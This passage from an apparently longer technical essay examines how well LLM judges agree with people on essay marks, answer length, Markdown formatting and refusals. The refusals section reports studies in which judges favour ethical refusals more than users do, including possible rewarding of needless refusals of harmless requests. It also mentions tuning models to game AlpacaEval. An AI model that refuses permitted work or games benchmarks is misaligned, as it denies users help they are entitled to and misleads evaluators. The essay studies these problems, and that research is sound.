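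Closeness also matters in single-answer scoring, where the hard cases are near a boundary between marks. The two riddle judges of Nguyen and colleagues were most lenient on the strongest models. Both judges accepted 9.0% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected, and 6.9% of those from GPT-5.5. This is probably because a strong model's wrong answers are more often near misses, although a preference for certain models could also contribute.

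The OpRaise project, led by the University of Cambridge, had versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 essays by psychology students at three British universities, according to 24tv.ua's *ИИ не способен адекватно оценивать тексты, написанные человеком*, a Russian-language news story. The models matched the lecturers' marks 35% to 65% of the time. Agreement was highest at Cambridge, at 63%, and lowest at Manchester Metropolitan University, at 35%. The models also marked closer to the middle than the lecturers did, typically giving a few points less to essays that lecturers had marked at 75 and a few points more to those marked at 50. They were least accurate near the boundaries between degree classes and between a pass and a fail.

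Errors of this kind cancel out in an average, so the signed gap over all the essays could be near zero while the best students lose marks and the weakest gain them. The analyst has to calculate the gap separately for essays with low, middle and high marks. Even then, some pull towards the middle would appear with a second lecturer, because a mark of 75 is partly luck and a second marker will on average give the same essay somewhat less. A fair test compares the models with a second lecturer on the same essays, or checks whether the models' marks are less spread out than the lecturers'. The news story gives neither comparison, nor a human baseline for any of the universities.

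The model's tendency to pull marks towards the middle could also explain part of the difference in agreement between universities. If a model gives the right degree class to 80% of middling essays and 20% of very good or very poor ones, it will agree with the lecturers 62% of the time at a university where 70% of essays are middling, but only 35% of the time where 25% are middling. Real universities are unlikely to differ that much in their mix of essays, so different marking standards probably contribute as well. Comparing agreement at each level of marks across universities would show how much those standards matter.

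## Length and formatting

Judges often prefer longer answers, but so do people, and sometimes the longer answer is better. An analyst therefore has to check whether a judge favours length more than people do. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt at this in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*. They first had GPT-4 compare one small model's answers to the same creative prompt. When the lengths differed enough, GPT-4 almost always chose the longer answer, but they noted that the longer answers may simply have been better. They then gave GPT-4 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human choices between two answers. GPT-4 usually agreed with people when they had chosen the longer answer, but often disagreed when they had chosen the shorter one.

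Their bias measure is the judge's error rate when people prefer the shorter answer minus its error rate when they prefer the longer. In the earlier notation, it is

bias = J / (J + N) − H / (B + H)

The result was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5, where a positive value means a lean towards longer answers. Both models are long out of date, but the measure is worth examining because it is easy to misread.

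### The trap in slicing by the human vote

Suppose a judge and a human rater compare 4,000 pairs of answers, and the longer answer is truly better in 2,800 of them (70%). Each picks the better answer 85% of the time, whether it is the longer or the shorter one, and their errors are independent.

| | Judge chooses longer | Judge chooses shorter | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human chooses longer | 2,050 | 510 | 80% |
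| Human chooses shorter | 510 | 930 | 65% |

Neither the judge nor the human has a length bias, and each chooses the longer answer in 2,560 pairs. Yet agreement is 15 points lower where the human chose the shorter answer, and the measure of Saito and colleagues comes to about 0.15. This happens because the human is wrong 29% of the time when choosing the shorter answer, compared with 7% when choosing the longer one. Many of the judge's apparent errors where the human chose the shorter answer are therefore corrections of human errors. A perfect judge would score 0.22 and so look even more biased.

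If the longer answer were better in 85% of pairs, the same unbiased rater and judge would score 0.33, as GPT-4 did. People would then choose the longer answer in about three quarters of pairs, which may be more than they did in HH-RLHF. GPT-4 may well have had a real length bias, but this measure can't show that it did.

The remedy is to slice by the length difference, which the analyst knows before anyone votes, and to compare how often the judge and the human choose the longer answer. In the example, both choose it 64% of the time, so the signed gap is zero. Because of the random errors noted earlier, a perfect judge would choose the longer answer six percentage points more often than this human, so small gaps still need caution.

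Using several length bins also helps. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pairs, the overall gap is less than 5 points, but nearly all of it comes from one bin.

| Length of the longer answer | Pairs | Judge prefers longer | Human prefers longer | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1.25 times the shorter | 400 | 52% | 51% | 1 point |
| 1.25 to 2 times | 400 | 60% | 59% | 1 point |
| Over 2 times | 200 | 81% | 61% | 20 points |

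Saito and colleagues acknowledge that their single number has the same weakness, since it doesn't distinguish slightly longer answers from much longer ones. Refusals tend to be short, so pairs with exactly one refusal should go in a separate slice before these checks.

### The Bridge model

Bridge, the regression model by Maia Polo and colleagues mentioned earlier, estimates the gaps for many features at once. It assumes that every answer, or pair of answers, has a hidden human score. For a pair, a high score means that people tend to prefer the second answer, and two cutoffs divide the scale into "first wins", "tie" and "second wins". The judge has a hidden score of its own:

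judge's score = β × human score + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + …

Each x is a feature, such as the difference in length, and β allows the judge's scale to be wider or narrower than the human one. Each γ is how much more credit the judge gives a feature than people do. If the judge and people reward length equally, the γ for length is zero, and if the judge rewards it less, γ is negative.

The fitting procedure has four steps:

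1. Find the probability that the judge gives each verdict. For the GPT judges, the researchers read it from the probabilities the model assigned to the possible replies. They ran the other judges 50 times on each item, with written reasoning, and counted the verdicts.
2. Convert these probabilities into the judge's hidden score. With only two verdicts, the score is the log odds, so a judge that picks the second answer 80% of the time has a score of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39.
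3. Rearrange the equation so that the human score equals (judge's score − γ₁x₁ − γ₂x₂ − …) / β. Then fit an ordered logistic regression that predicts the human labels from the judge's score and the features. This gives estimates of β, the cutoffs and every γ.
4. Calculate a p-value for each γ and correct for the number of features tested, here with the Benjamini-Yekutieli method.

The researchers applied Bridge to 5,000 votes from Chatbot Arena and to 2,780 answers from BigGen Bench, where people had marked each answer against a rubric. They standardized every feature, so each coefficient below is the effect of a change of one standard deviation. All the coefficients are significant at the 5% level after the correction.

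| Judge | Length, Arena | Creativity, Arena | Bold text, Arena | Length, BigGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.54 | −0.32 | +0.25 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | −2.05 | −1.27 | +0.74 | −0.83 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.02 | −0.64 | +0.50 | −0.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.61 | −1.10 | +0.77 | −0.78 |
| Selene-1-Mini | −1.17 | −0.78 | +0.66 | −0.44 |
| Prometheus-v2 | −1.20 | −0.77 | +0.62 | −0.74 |

All six judges gave length less credit than people did in both datasets. On Chatbot Arena, they also gave less credit for creativity and more for bold text. GPT-4.1's −0.54 means that if people would split evenly on a pair in which one answer is a standard deviation longer and the other features are equal, GPT-4.1 would choose the longer answer about 37% of the time, ignoring ties. On BigGen Bench, there was no significant gap for bold text or creativity. The judges did give less credit than people for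 a positive tone, and four of the six gave significantly more for code blocks.

The differences between judges are harder to interpret because the coefficients are in units of each judge's own score. GPT-4.1-nano's three Arena coefficients are all three to four times as large as GPT-4.1's, which suggests that GPT-4.1-nano's probabilities are more extreme, not that it is unusually biased against long answers. An analyst should divide the coefficients by β before comparing judges.

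Maia Polo and colleagues also split the Arena questions into technical and non-technical ones. No gap was significant on technical questions after the correction. They suggest that judges and people diverge mainly on subjective content, but warn that the smaller sample made gaps harder to detect. For length, the smaller sample is the more convincing explanation. The six length coefficients cover similar ranges on technical questions (−0.60 to −2.36) and on the others (−0.55 to −2.45), and before the correction all six were significant on technical questions too. Bridge needs a lot of data to find such gaps. With a random half of the items, it detected only 60% of the gaps that were significant in the full BigGen data and 46% of those in the Arena data.

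The judges' instructions could explain part of the length result. On Chatbot Arena, the three non-GPT judges had instructions to consider whether an answer was concise. The GPT judges' prompt did not mention conciseness, but their coefficients have the same sign.

A more serious concern is that slicing by the judge's verdict misleads in the same way as slicing by the human vote. Bridge predicts the human label from the judge's score, and its equation has no term for the judge's random errors. In the example of 4,000 pairs, people and the judge have the same preference for length. Yet people chose the longer answer in 35% of the pairs where the judge chose the shorter, and chose the shorter in only 20% of the pairs where the judge chose the longer. A regression of the human vote on the judge's verdict and length would therefore show an extra human preference for length (about 0.4 in log odds),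 wrongly implying that the judge undervalues it.

Noise may therefore explain some of the negative length coefficients. GPT-4.1, the most capable of the six judges, has the coefficients closest to zero, as we would expect if noise were the cause. The researchers checked that Bridge can recover a planted bias, but in that test one model supplied both the "human" ratings and the judge's, so the two had no independent errors. The bold text result is more robust, because noise makes a judge seem to undervalue what people like. It could make a judge seem to overvalue bold text only if people disliked bold text.

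### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

A widely used adjustment assumes that judges reward length too much. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers to 805 instructions against those of a fixed baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The model's score is its win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that this score was easy to manipulate. When they told the baseline model to answer in as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own standard answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they told it to be concise, the win rate fell to 22.9%.

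Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, in which the log odds of a win are the sum of three terms:

- a model term, for how good the model is compared with the baseline;
- a length term, φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation), where φ is how much length matters for that model;
- an instruction term, for how hard the question is and how the model copes with hard questions.

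The tanh function levels off, so going from one to two standard deviations longer adds much less than going from zero to one. The controlled win rate is the average predicted chance of winning over all instructions, with the length term set to zero. For example, suppose the model and instruction terms add up to −0.4 on some question, φ is 1, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The predicted chance of a win is then 59% with the length term and 40% without it.

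With the adjustment, the baseline model's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the three prompts. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07). A developer could try to game the adjustment by shortening a model's answers to the questions it handles badly, so that the regression would attribute the losses to length and add the points back. A mild penalty on large values of φ prevents this.

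The adjustment needs every model to write some answers longer than the baseline's and some shorter. If a model always writes longer ones, the data don't show how it would do at equal length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) raises this problem for a model whose answers had grown by 1,883 characters on average during training, and suggests prompting such a model for shorter answers as well. The same limit applies to any regression on length, including one that compares judge and human votes.

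An adjustment that removes every effect of length from a judge's verdicts may also remove some of what people want. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* splits a win rate into desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness and does not depend on length, and the amount of information in the answer, which does. In its controlled experiments, length affected verdicts through the amount of information, which people also value.

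### Why the results point in different directions

In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) had three native speakers and GPT-4 vote on each of 21,690 pairs of answers in ten Indian languages. They then plotted how often the longer answer won at different gaps in length. Both people and GPT-4 slightly preferred the longer answer. When the gap was 40 to 100 words, GPT-4 chose the longer answer about 60% of the time, and people slightly more often. The preference was weaker beyond 100 words, possibly because very long answers in these languages contained gibberish. The difference between GPT-4 and people could be chance, because it is small and all the pairs come from 200 prompts.

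| Study | Judge | Human reference | What it compares | Judge's apparent lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saito and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-3.5 | One choice per pair | Agreement, split by the human vote | Towards long |
| Dubois and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Chatbot Arena's ranking | Whole models | Towards long |
| Maia Polo and colleagues | Six judges, then GPT-4 Turbo | Arena votes and BigGen marks | Single items | Towards short |
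| Watts and colleagues | GPT-4 | Three native speakers per pair | Single pairs | Slightly towards short |

Differences between judges can't explain the whole conflict, because GPT-4 Turbo is among the judges on both sides. When Maia Polo and colleagues ran Bridge on it, the length coefficient was −0.90 on Chatbot Arena and −0.49 on BigGen Bench.

Studies of length bias differ partly because they measure different things. A judge can favour long answers and still favour them less than people do. If it chooses the longer answer in 60% of pairs and people do so in 65%, it leans towards length in absolute terms, but its signed gap from people is −5 points. Adjusting the judge down to 50% would widen the gap to 15 points. Maia Polo and colleagues argue for this reason against correcting judges in absolute terms when the goal is to match people.

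People on Chatbot Arena favor longer answers. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added length, headings, bold text and lists to the regression that produces the site's ranking. Length mattered by far the most. With style held constant, GPT-4o-mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

An adjustment can improve a ranking of models even if it makes the judge's verdicts on single pairs less like those of people. Removing the effect of length brought AlpacaEval closer to the Arena ranking, probably because whole models differ in ways that single pairs don't show. Developers of open models could tune them to do well on AlpacaEval, and Dubois and colleagues found that the models that lost most from the adjustment were open models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Among these models, extra length may have been partly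 a sign of tuning towards the benchmark, and so a poor guide to what people would prefer.

The raters also differ, since Chatbot Arena's voters ask their own questions and PARIKSHA's raters were paid workers who read the answers on a smartphone. In the earlier studies of program explanations and Rwandan health questions, which asked about brevity or irrelevant content, model judges were usually more lenient than people. Someone may well prefer the longer of two answers overall and still mark it down for padding when asked about it.

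When a judge is used in training, its agreement with people matters most on answers to the same question, because the training algorithm compares such answers. Agreement measured on whole models is a poor substitute, as is agreement measured with a rubric or group of raters unlike the developer's own.

### Separating features that occur together

Long answers tend to have more headings, lists and bold text, so a gap between the judge and people that appears under one feature can come from another. Suppose a judge is neutral about length but picks the answer with more bold text 20 percentage points more often than people do. In 800 of 1,000 pairs, the longer answer has more bold text, and in the other 200 it has less. The signed gap for longer answers is +20 points in the first group and −20 in the second. Overall it is 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 20 = 12 points, which looks like a length bias.

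A regression can separate the two. For each pair, let d be 1 if only the judge chose the longer answer, −1 if only the human did, and 0 if they agreed. Let f be 1 if the longer answer has more bold text and −1 if it has less. The analyst then fits

d = a + b × f

where a is the gap for length when formatting is balanced, and b is the gap for bold text. In this example, a + b = 20 points and a − b = −20 points, so a is zero and b is 20 points. To include more features, the analyst records every difference as first answer minus second, defines d in the same way, and adds a coefficient for each feature. Standard errors should allow for pairs that share a prompt.

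This regression avoids both problems described above because it predicts the difference between the two verdicts without holding either one fixed. In the example of 4,000 pairs, it would correctly find no length gap. Its precision depends on the number of unusual pairs in which the longer answer has less formatting. If only 20 of the 1,000 pairs were like that, and the judge and human disagreed on 30% of pairs, the margin of error on the length gap would be about 11 points either way. A more precise estimate would require labels on more of these unusual pairs.

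An analyst can also compare lengths as Li and colleagues did, by dividing the difference in length by the total length of the two answers. Unlike a plain ratio, the result can never exceed 1, so very short answers don't produce extreme values.

Even a strong association may explain only part of a judge's preference. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a judge compared 60 pairs of stories, each with one by a reasoning model and one by an ordinary model. It preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 pairs, while people preferred it 55.2% of the time. The judge gave higher engagement scores to stories with shorter sentences (the correlation with sentence length was −0.70), and GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's. But sentence length barely differed between the stories by DeepSeek's two models, and the judge still chose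 the reasoning model's story in 19 of 20 pairs. Before fitting a model, an analyst can quickly test a suspected feature by looking at pairs that match on it.

### Lengthening and shortening answers on purpose

A regression can adjust only for recorded features. Li and colleagues give the example of a step-by-step explanation, which makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. A regression without a measure of quality would attribute the improvement to length. Editing an answer without changing its content avoids this problem.

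Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges this way. For 50 pairs, a model expanded a short answer from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding facts, so an unbiased judge should call these pairs ties. For another 25 pairs, Soumik cut a thorough answer to about 40% of its length, so the longer version was more complete. A third set of 50 pairs had the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, the markup that chatbots use for headings, lists and bold text. The judges saw each of these pairs in both orders. In the table, a lean is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer or Markdown version, minus the share in which it chose the other.

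| Judge | Lean towards padded length | Chose the complete answer over the cut one | Lean towards Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +44 points | 88% | +40 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +40 | 100% | +76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +24 | 100% | +72 |
| GPT-4o | −4 | 96% | +10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −12 | 100% | +68 |

The first two columns have to be read together, because a judge that prefers the complete answer to the cut one may be responding to completeness or to length alone. The padded pairs distinguish these explanations, because their extra length adds nothing. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favoured length for its own sake. With 50 pairs, the margin of error on a lean can reach 28 points, so the results for GPT-4o and Claude are compatible with no lean, and the result for Gemini 2.5 Flash is borderline. These models are now old, but the spread between them shows that an analyst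 can't assume one judge's length bias applies to another.

A judge's lean measured under one prompt isn't safe to carry over to another either. When the prompt required step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, GPT-4o's lean on the same pairs went from −4 points to +26, and Claude's went from −12 to +6.

The experiment can show that length caused a preference, which the studies of existing answers could not. But the cause may not be length alone, because one model wrote all the padding and its style may differ from that of other long answers. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the version meant to be longer came out shorter than the original, so Soumik scored each verdict by which answer was actually longer.

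No one collected human labels on the padded or cut answers, so these figures show how far the judges lean, not whether they lean more or less than people do. People might like the padded answers too. The next step is to have raters compare the edited pairs as well, which would add a human reference to the experiment.

Soumik did this on a small scale for Markdown. Two people compared 30 of the pairs and preferred the Markdown version 57% of the time. GPT-4o preferred it 53% of the time, and the other four judges between 73% and 97%. Two raters are very few, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs, but the largest gaps between judges and raters, of up to 40 points, are too wide to attribute to chance. These gaps also fit the Bridge result for bold text on Chatbot Arena, which came from different judges, raters and methods. The evidence that judges overvalue formatting is therefore more consistent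 than the evidence about length.

The preference for Markdown varied by topic. Claude chose Markdown every time on mathematics and factual questions but showed no preference on creative writing, where GPT-4o preferred plain prose by 45 points. Headings and lists may make technical answers easier to read, so some of the preference for Markdown there could be legitimate, and human labels for each topic would show how much.

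Edited pairs that test formatting also need to control for length. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) limits the length ratio to 2 in its tests of biases other than length. According to *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026), a judge's measured preference for a Markdown bullet point depends on the length of the text it is attached to. A test that adds bullets only to one-line answers may therefore mismeasure this preference in long answers, so the edited set should include answers as long as those the policy writes.

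## Refusals

Refusals tend to be short, so a judge's length bias affects how it rates them. A judge can also value refusal itself differently than people do. The main evidence for this comes from *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025), which separates ethical refusals, such as declining to explain how to hack a computer, from technical refusals, where the model lacks the ability or information to answer, such as when asked for the current gold price.

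The data are 49,938 pairs of answers from single-question conversations on Chatbot Arena, each with the vote of the user who asked the question. Pasch had two judges, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B, compare the same pairs and allowed them to declare ties.

To find the refusals, Pasch used a classifier from an earlier paper, *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (2025). To build it, Pasch searched for pairs of answers containing phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", had one person label 3,500 answers from those pairs, and trained a small language model on the labels. The classifier sorts answers into five types with 88% accuracy: normal answers, the two kinds of refusal, and two kinds of disclaimer, in which the model mentions an ethical concern or a limitation but still attempts the task. About 35% of the labelled answers were refusals, compared with 6% in the full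 data, so the classifier's accuracy on the full data may differ. Some errors are unavoidable because people also disagree about borderline cases. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed on 90% to 95% of answers, and the examples they disputed complied in part.

The table shows how often each type of answer won, lost and tied.

| Type of answer | Number | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
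|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87,054 | 36 / 33 / 31% | 46 / 44 / 9% | 50 / 47 / 3% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8 / 51 / 41% | 31 / 50 / 19% | 27 / 58 / 15% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16 / 46 / 39% | 27 / 59 / 14% | 24 / 66 / 9% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38 / 34 / 28% | 46 / 46 / 8% | 49 / 49 / 2% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30 / 39 / 31% | 43 / 48 / 9% | 44 / 53 / 3% |

Ethical refusals won almost four times as often when GPT-4o judged the responses as when users did, and more than three times as often when Llama did. Pasch calls this moderation bias. There was no similar gap for ethical disclaimers, so the judges seem to favour refusals themselves rather than any mention of ethics.

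### The comparison without ties

Users declared far more ties than the judges did. Because the judges picked a winner more often, normal answers also won more often with them than with users. This could explain part of the rise from 8% to 31%, so the next table compares three ways of treating ties.

| Share won by refusals | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical, ties counted as not winning | 8% | 31% | 27% |
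| Ethical, ties dropped | 14% | 38% | 32% |
| Ethical, ties counted as half a win | 28.5% | 40.5% | 34.5% |
| Technical, ties counted as not winning | 16% | 27% | 24% |
| Technical, ties dropped | 26% | 31% | 27% |
| Technical, ties counted as half a win | 35% | 34% | 29% |

Under all three treatments, both judges favour ethical refusals more than users do, by 12 to 25 points for GPT-4o and 6 to 19 points for Llama. For technical refusals, the direction of the gap depends on the treatment, so these figures are not evidence that judges favour refusals in general.

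None of the three treatments is ideal, because all of them include pairs in which both answers refused, and those pairs probably account for many of the users' ties. Dropping ties also compares users and judges on different pairs. The right slice is pairs with exactly one refusal. The earlier paper comes close to this for users, reporting that ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against a normal answer and technical refusals won 13%. Pasch gives no matching figures for the judges.

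Random errors pull a judge's share towards one half, so they could also explain part of the gap. As a rough check, suppose GPT-4o shares users' view of technical refusals and only adds random errors. With ties dropped, an error rate of about 12% would move the technical share from 26% to the observed 31%. The same rate would move the ethical share from 14% to 22%, leaving 16 of the 25 points unexplained. The same calculation for Llama leaves 17 of 18 points unexplained.

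### The regression results

Pasch also fitted linear regressions that predict whether an answer wins from its type, its length, its similarity in meaning to the prompt, and the same features of the opposing answer. They account for pairs in which both answers refuse, and they separate the effect of refusing from that of being short. A coefficient of −0.322 means the chance of winning falls by 32.2 percentage points.

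| Effect on the chance of winning | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusal | −0.322 | −0.115 | −0.232 |
| Technical refusal | −0.200 | −0.198 | −0.294 |
| One standard deviation longer | +0.108 | +0.058 | +0.135 |

Users penalize ethical refusals more than technical ones, while both judges, GPT-4o and Llama, penalize technical refusals more. GPT-4o's penalty is 21 points smaller than the users' for ethical refusals and almost the same for technical ones. Llama's is 9 points smaller than the users' for ethical refusals and 9 points larger for technical ones. The reversal appears under every treatment of ties, which makes it the most reliable result in the study.

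The sizes of the coefficients are harder to compare because ties affect them too. Among normal answers, users picked a winner 69% of the time and Llama 97%, so even with the same preferences as users, Llama could have coefficients about 1.4 times as large. These would be −0.28 for technical refusals and +0.15 for length. Llama's actual coefficients are close to these, so it may not differ much from users on either. For ethical refusals, the same scaling would give about −0.45, which is about twice Llama's actual penalty.

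GPT-4o rewards length about half as much as users do, even though it declares ties less often. This agrees with the Bridge results, in which judges gave length less credit than Arena voters did. Because refusals are short, a weaker preference for length would help them slightly with GPT-4o, but the refusal coefficients already exclude this effect, or at least its linear part.

The judge regressions do not control for which model wrote each answer. In the earlier paper, a regression with that control estimated the users' penalty for ethical refusals at 37 points instead of 32, which suggests that the models that refused most were otherwise better liked. If a judge favors particular models, that could explain some of its apparent preference for refusals.

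### How little the headline moves

At most 2,655 of the 49,938 pairs, or 5.3%, contain an ethical refusal. Suppose a judge agrees with users on 80% of the other pairs but only 50% of these. Headline agreement is then

0.947 × 80% + 0.053 × 50% = 78.4%

If agreement on ethical refusals falls by 30 points, overall agreement falls by only 1.6 points, which is less than the sampling margin of a validation with 1,000 labels. Dropping ties shrinks the overall fall to 1.4 points. Users tied more often on refusals than on other answers, so ethical refusals make up only about 4.6% of the remaining pairs.

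The 30 points are an assumption, because Pasch reports how often each type of answer won but not how often judge and user agreed on the same pair. The totals only set a minimum for disagreement. GPT-4o and users must have given different verdicts on at least 23% of the ethical refusals, since GPT-4o counted that many more of them as wins. The minimum for normal answers is almost as high, at about 22%, because GPT-4o and users declared ties at different rates. Calculating the agreement rate for refusals requires the individual votes.

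### Requests that deserved a refusal

The meaning of a preference for refusals depends on whether the requests were dangerous or harmless. In the earlier paper, Pasch ran OpenAI's moderation tool on the prompts that led to the 2,655 ethical refusals, and it flagged 30% of them. The other 70% included jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Users preferred the refusal in 11% of comparisons on flagged prompts and 7% on the rest, or about 20% and 11% with ties dropped. On prompts that the tool classed as seeking help with illegal activity, the figure was 15%, or about 31% without ties.

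The judge study does not split the judges' verdicts by moderation flag, which is its most important gap. A judge that preferred refusals for flagged requests and answers for all others would choose the refusal in about 30% of these cases. With ties dropped, Llama chose it in 32% and GPT-4o in 38%, both much closer to 30% than the users' 14%. But the judges could have reached those totals by favouring refusals equally on dangerous and harmless requests, which would mean rewarding many needless refusals. Splitting the verdicts by flag would show whether they did, and would require no new human labels.

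### Whose verdict should be the reference

So far the reference has been the user who asked the question. Pasch doesn't say whether users or judges are right about refusals, and notes that refusals can protect children or meet legal duties even when users dislike them. But an analyst can't stay neutral when calculating a signed gap, and has to choose the user, a third party who reads both answers, or a written policy as the reference.

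Users know best what their requests were for, and a developer who wants to predict satisfaction should use their votes. Those votes are a poor guide when an answer would harm someone else. Even for technical refusals, where nobody else is at risk, relying on them can reward the wrong behaviour. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people correct answers, false answers and, in most groups, technical refusals. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers and least satisfied with refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. A judge that matched these users perfectly would prefer a false answer to an honest "I don't know". Before counting a judge's preference for a technical refusal as an error, the analyst should therefore check whether the competing answer was correct.

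Votes are also only one measure of how users react. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied whether users continue the conversation, using logs from 15 deployed models. Because model output is partly random, the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared how often users sent another message in the two cases, adjusting for the prompt's content and moderation score. Of the 19 combinations of a model and a group of conversations, 13 had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of those 13, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

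For one model, Koala-13b, users were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the gap fell to 3 points after adjusting for the prompt. People who send risky prompts often leave no matter how the model replies. Arena votes largely avoid this problem because both answers respond to the same prompt.

The drop in engagement after a refusal also depends on who is asking. For GPT-4o, it was 7.6 points in ordinary traffic and 2.9 points in a sample restricted to risky prompts. Users who send another message aren't necessarily satisfied. After a refusal, 58% of the non-empty follow-ups repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20% tried to get around the refusal. The loss of satisfied users is therefore probably at least as large as the measured drop. Developers can't determine from these figures how often a model should refuse, and Kireyev warns against training for engagement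 alone.

Compared with third-party raters, who have no stake in getting the answer, the same judge can look biased in the opposite direction. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined pairs of answers on which human annotators disagreed. When one answer complied with a sensitive request and the other refused, the judge preferred the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Of the 50 prompts they identified as most likely to divide people in WildBench, a benchmark scored by a judge, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and the judge preferred the complying answer in all 21.

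These results are compatible with Pasch's. With ties dropped, the judge in the first test chose the refusal 21% of the time and Pasch's judges chose it 32% to 38% of the time, so all of them usually preferred the answer that complied. They look too favorable to refusals compared with Arena users, who chose refusals even less often, and too unfavorable compared with annotators who were split. The comparison with split annotators is flawed, however, because selecting pairs on which people disagreed guarantees divided human votes. Any judge with a consistent preference will look one-sided on such pairs. A fair comparison would have the same third-party raters label every pair with exactly one refusal, including those on which they agree.

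What raters are asked matters as much as who they are. In PKU, a safety dataset of 82,100 pairs, human labels show which answer in each pair is safer and which is more helpful. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats the helpfulness label as the truth, so a judge that picks the safer answer counts as wrong wherever the two labels conflict. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a user study, asked people directly how ethically appropriate they found replies. The way the model responded explained about 22% of the variation in their ratings, while the user's intent explained 0.04%. Raters who are supposed to weigh intent probably need explicit instructions to do so.

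A written policy is the natural reference for a developer that has decided what its model should refuse. Trained raters can apply it to each request, and their disagreements then point to unclear wording that someone can fix. But policies change, sometimes without notice. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) tracked how several systems from OpenAI and DeepSeek handled more than 400 social issues, and detected policy changes, including unannounced ones. Labels based on a policy therefore need a date, because a judge's disagreement with labels from last year's version may only reflect the revision.

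For a judge that will be used in training, the analyst can choose the reference according to whether the policy allows the request. If it does, a refusal is needless and helps nobody, so the user's vote is a good reference for ethical refusals. If the policy forbids the request, the policy itself is the reference, and the user's vote only shows how unpopular the refusal is. The analyst then reports a signed gap for each group, because a judge can favor refusals too much in the first and too little in the second, and these errors would partly cancel in a single pooled figure.

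### How far the evidence is out of date

Pasch's judges date from 2024, and the answers come from 2023 and 2024 models. No replication with current judges appears to have been published, so the size of the gap today is unknown, as is its direction for any particular judge. The newer judges in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study agreed almost perfectly on which replies were refusals but applied very different standards of safety, so a result for one judge is unlikely to hold for all of them. Kireyev's logs run somewhat later, from 2023 to mid-2025. Across three versions of GPT-4 released between March 2023 and January 2024, the penalty for a refusal fell from 17.4 points to 13.4 and then 9.8.

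The wording of refusals may have changed as well. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, from Claude Opus 3 and GPT-4o to GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models complied fully or partly 21% of the time. Most of their refusals were explicit and gave a moral reason, the kind that Arena users liked least, but many offered or supplied a safer alternative. Li and colleagues also separate refusals in which the model cites the system's own rules from those in which it calls the request wrong. Pasch's ethical category combines the two, though users might well react differently to them.

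The wording of a refusal affects how both users and judges respond to it. In Pasch's earlier paper, ethical refusals that were one standard deviation longer had a win rate 9 points higher among users. In the logs of one GPT-4 version, short refusals reduced re-engagement by 16.6 points and long ones by 9.6. When Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of refusals that divided the annotators, the judge preferred those that encouraged the user to seek professional help, by 77% to 12%, and those that criticised the request, by 65% to 25%. If users dislike being lectured, as Pasch suspects, the second preference would widen the gap between them and the judge.

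Testing a current judge on the old answers is easy, because the Arena votes already exist and Pasch has released the classifier and its labels. The analyst keeps the pairs with exactly one refusal, separates ethical from technical refusals and flagged from unflagged prompts, and runs the judge in both answer orders. This would show whether the judge still disagrees with the users of 2023 and 2024. A stronger model can improve the labels. GPT-5.5 correctly identified the reason for a refusal in 72 of the 77 cases that Li and colleagues checked. To learn how the judge treats the refusals that current models write, the analyst needs new answers from those models and new human labels, with enough refusals of each wording to compare them.

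## Model family

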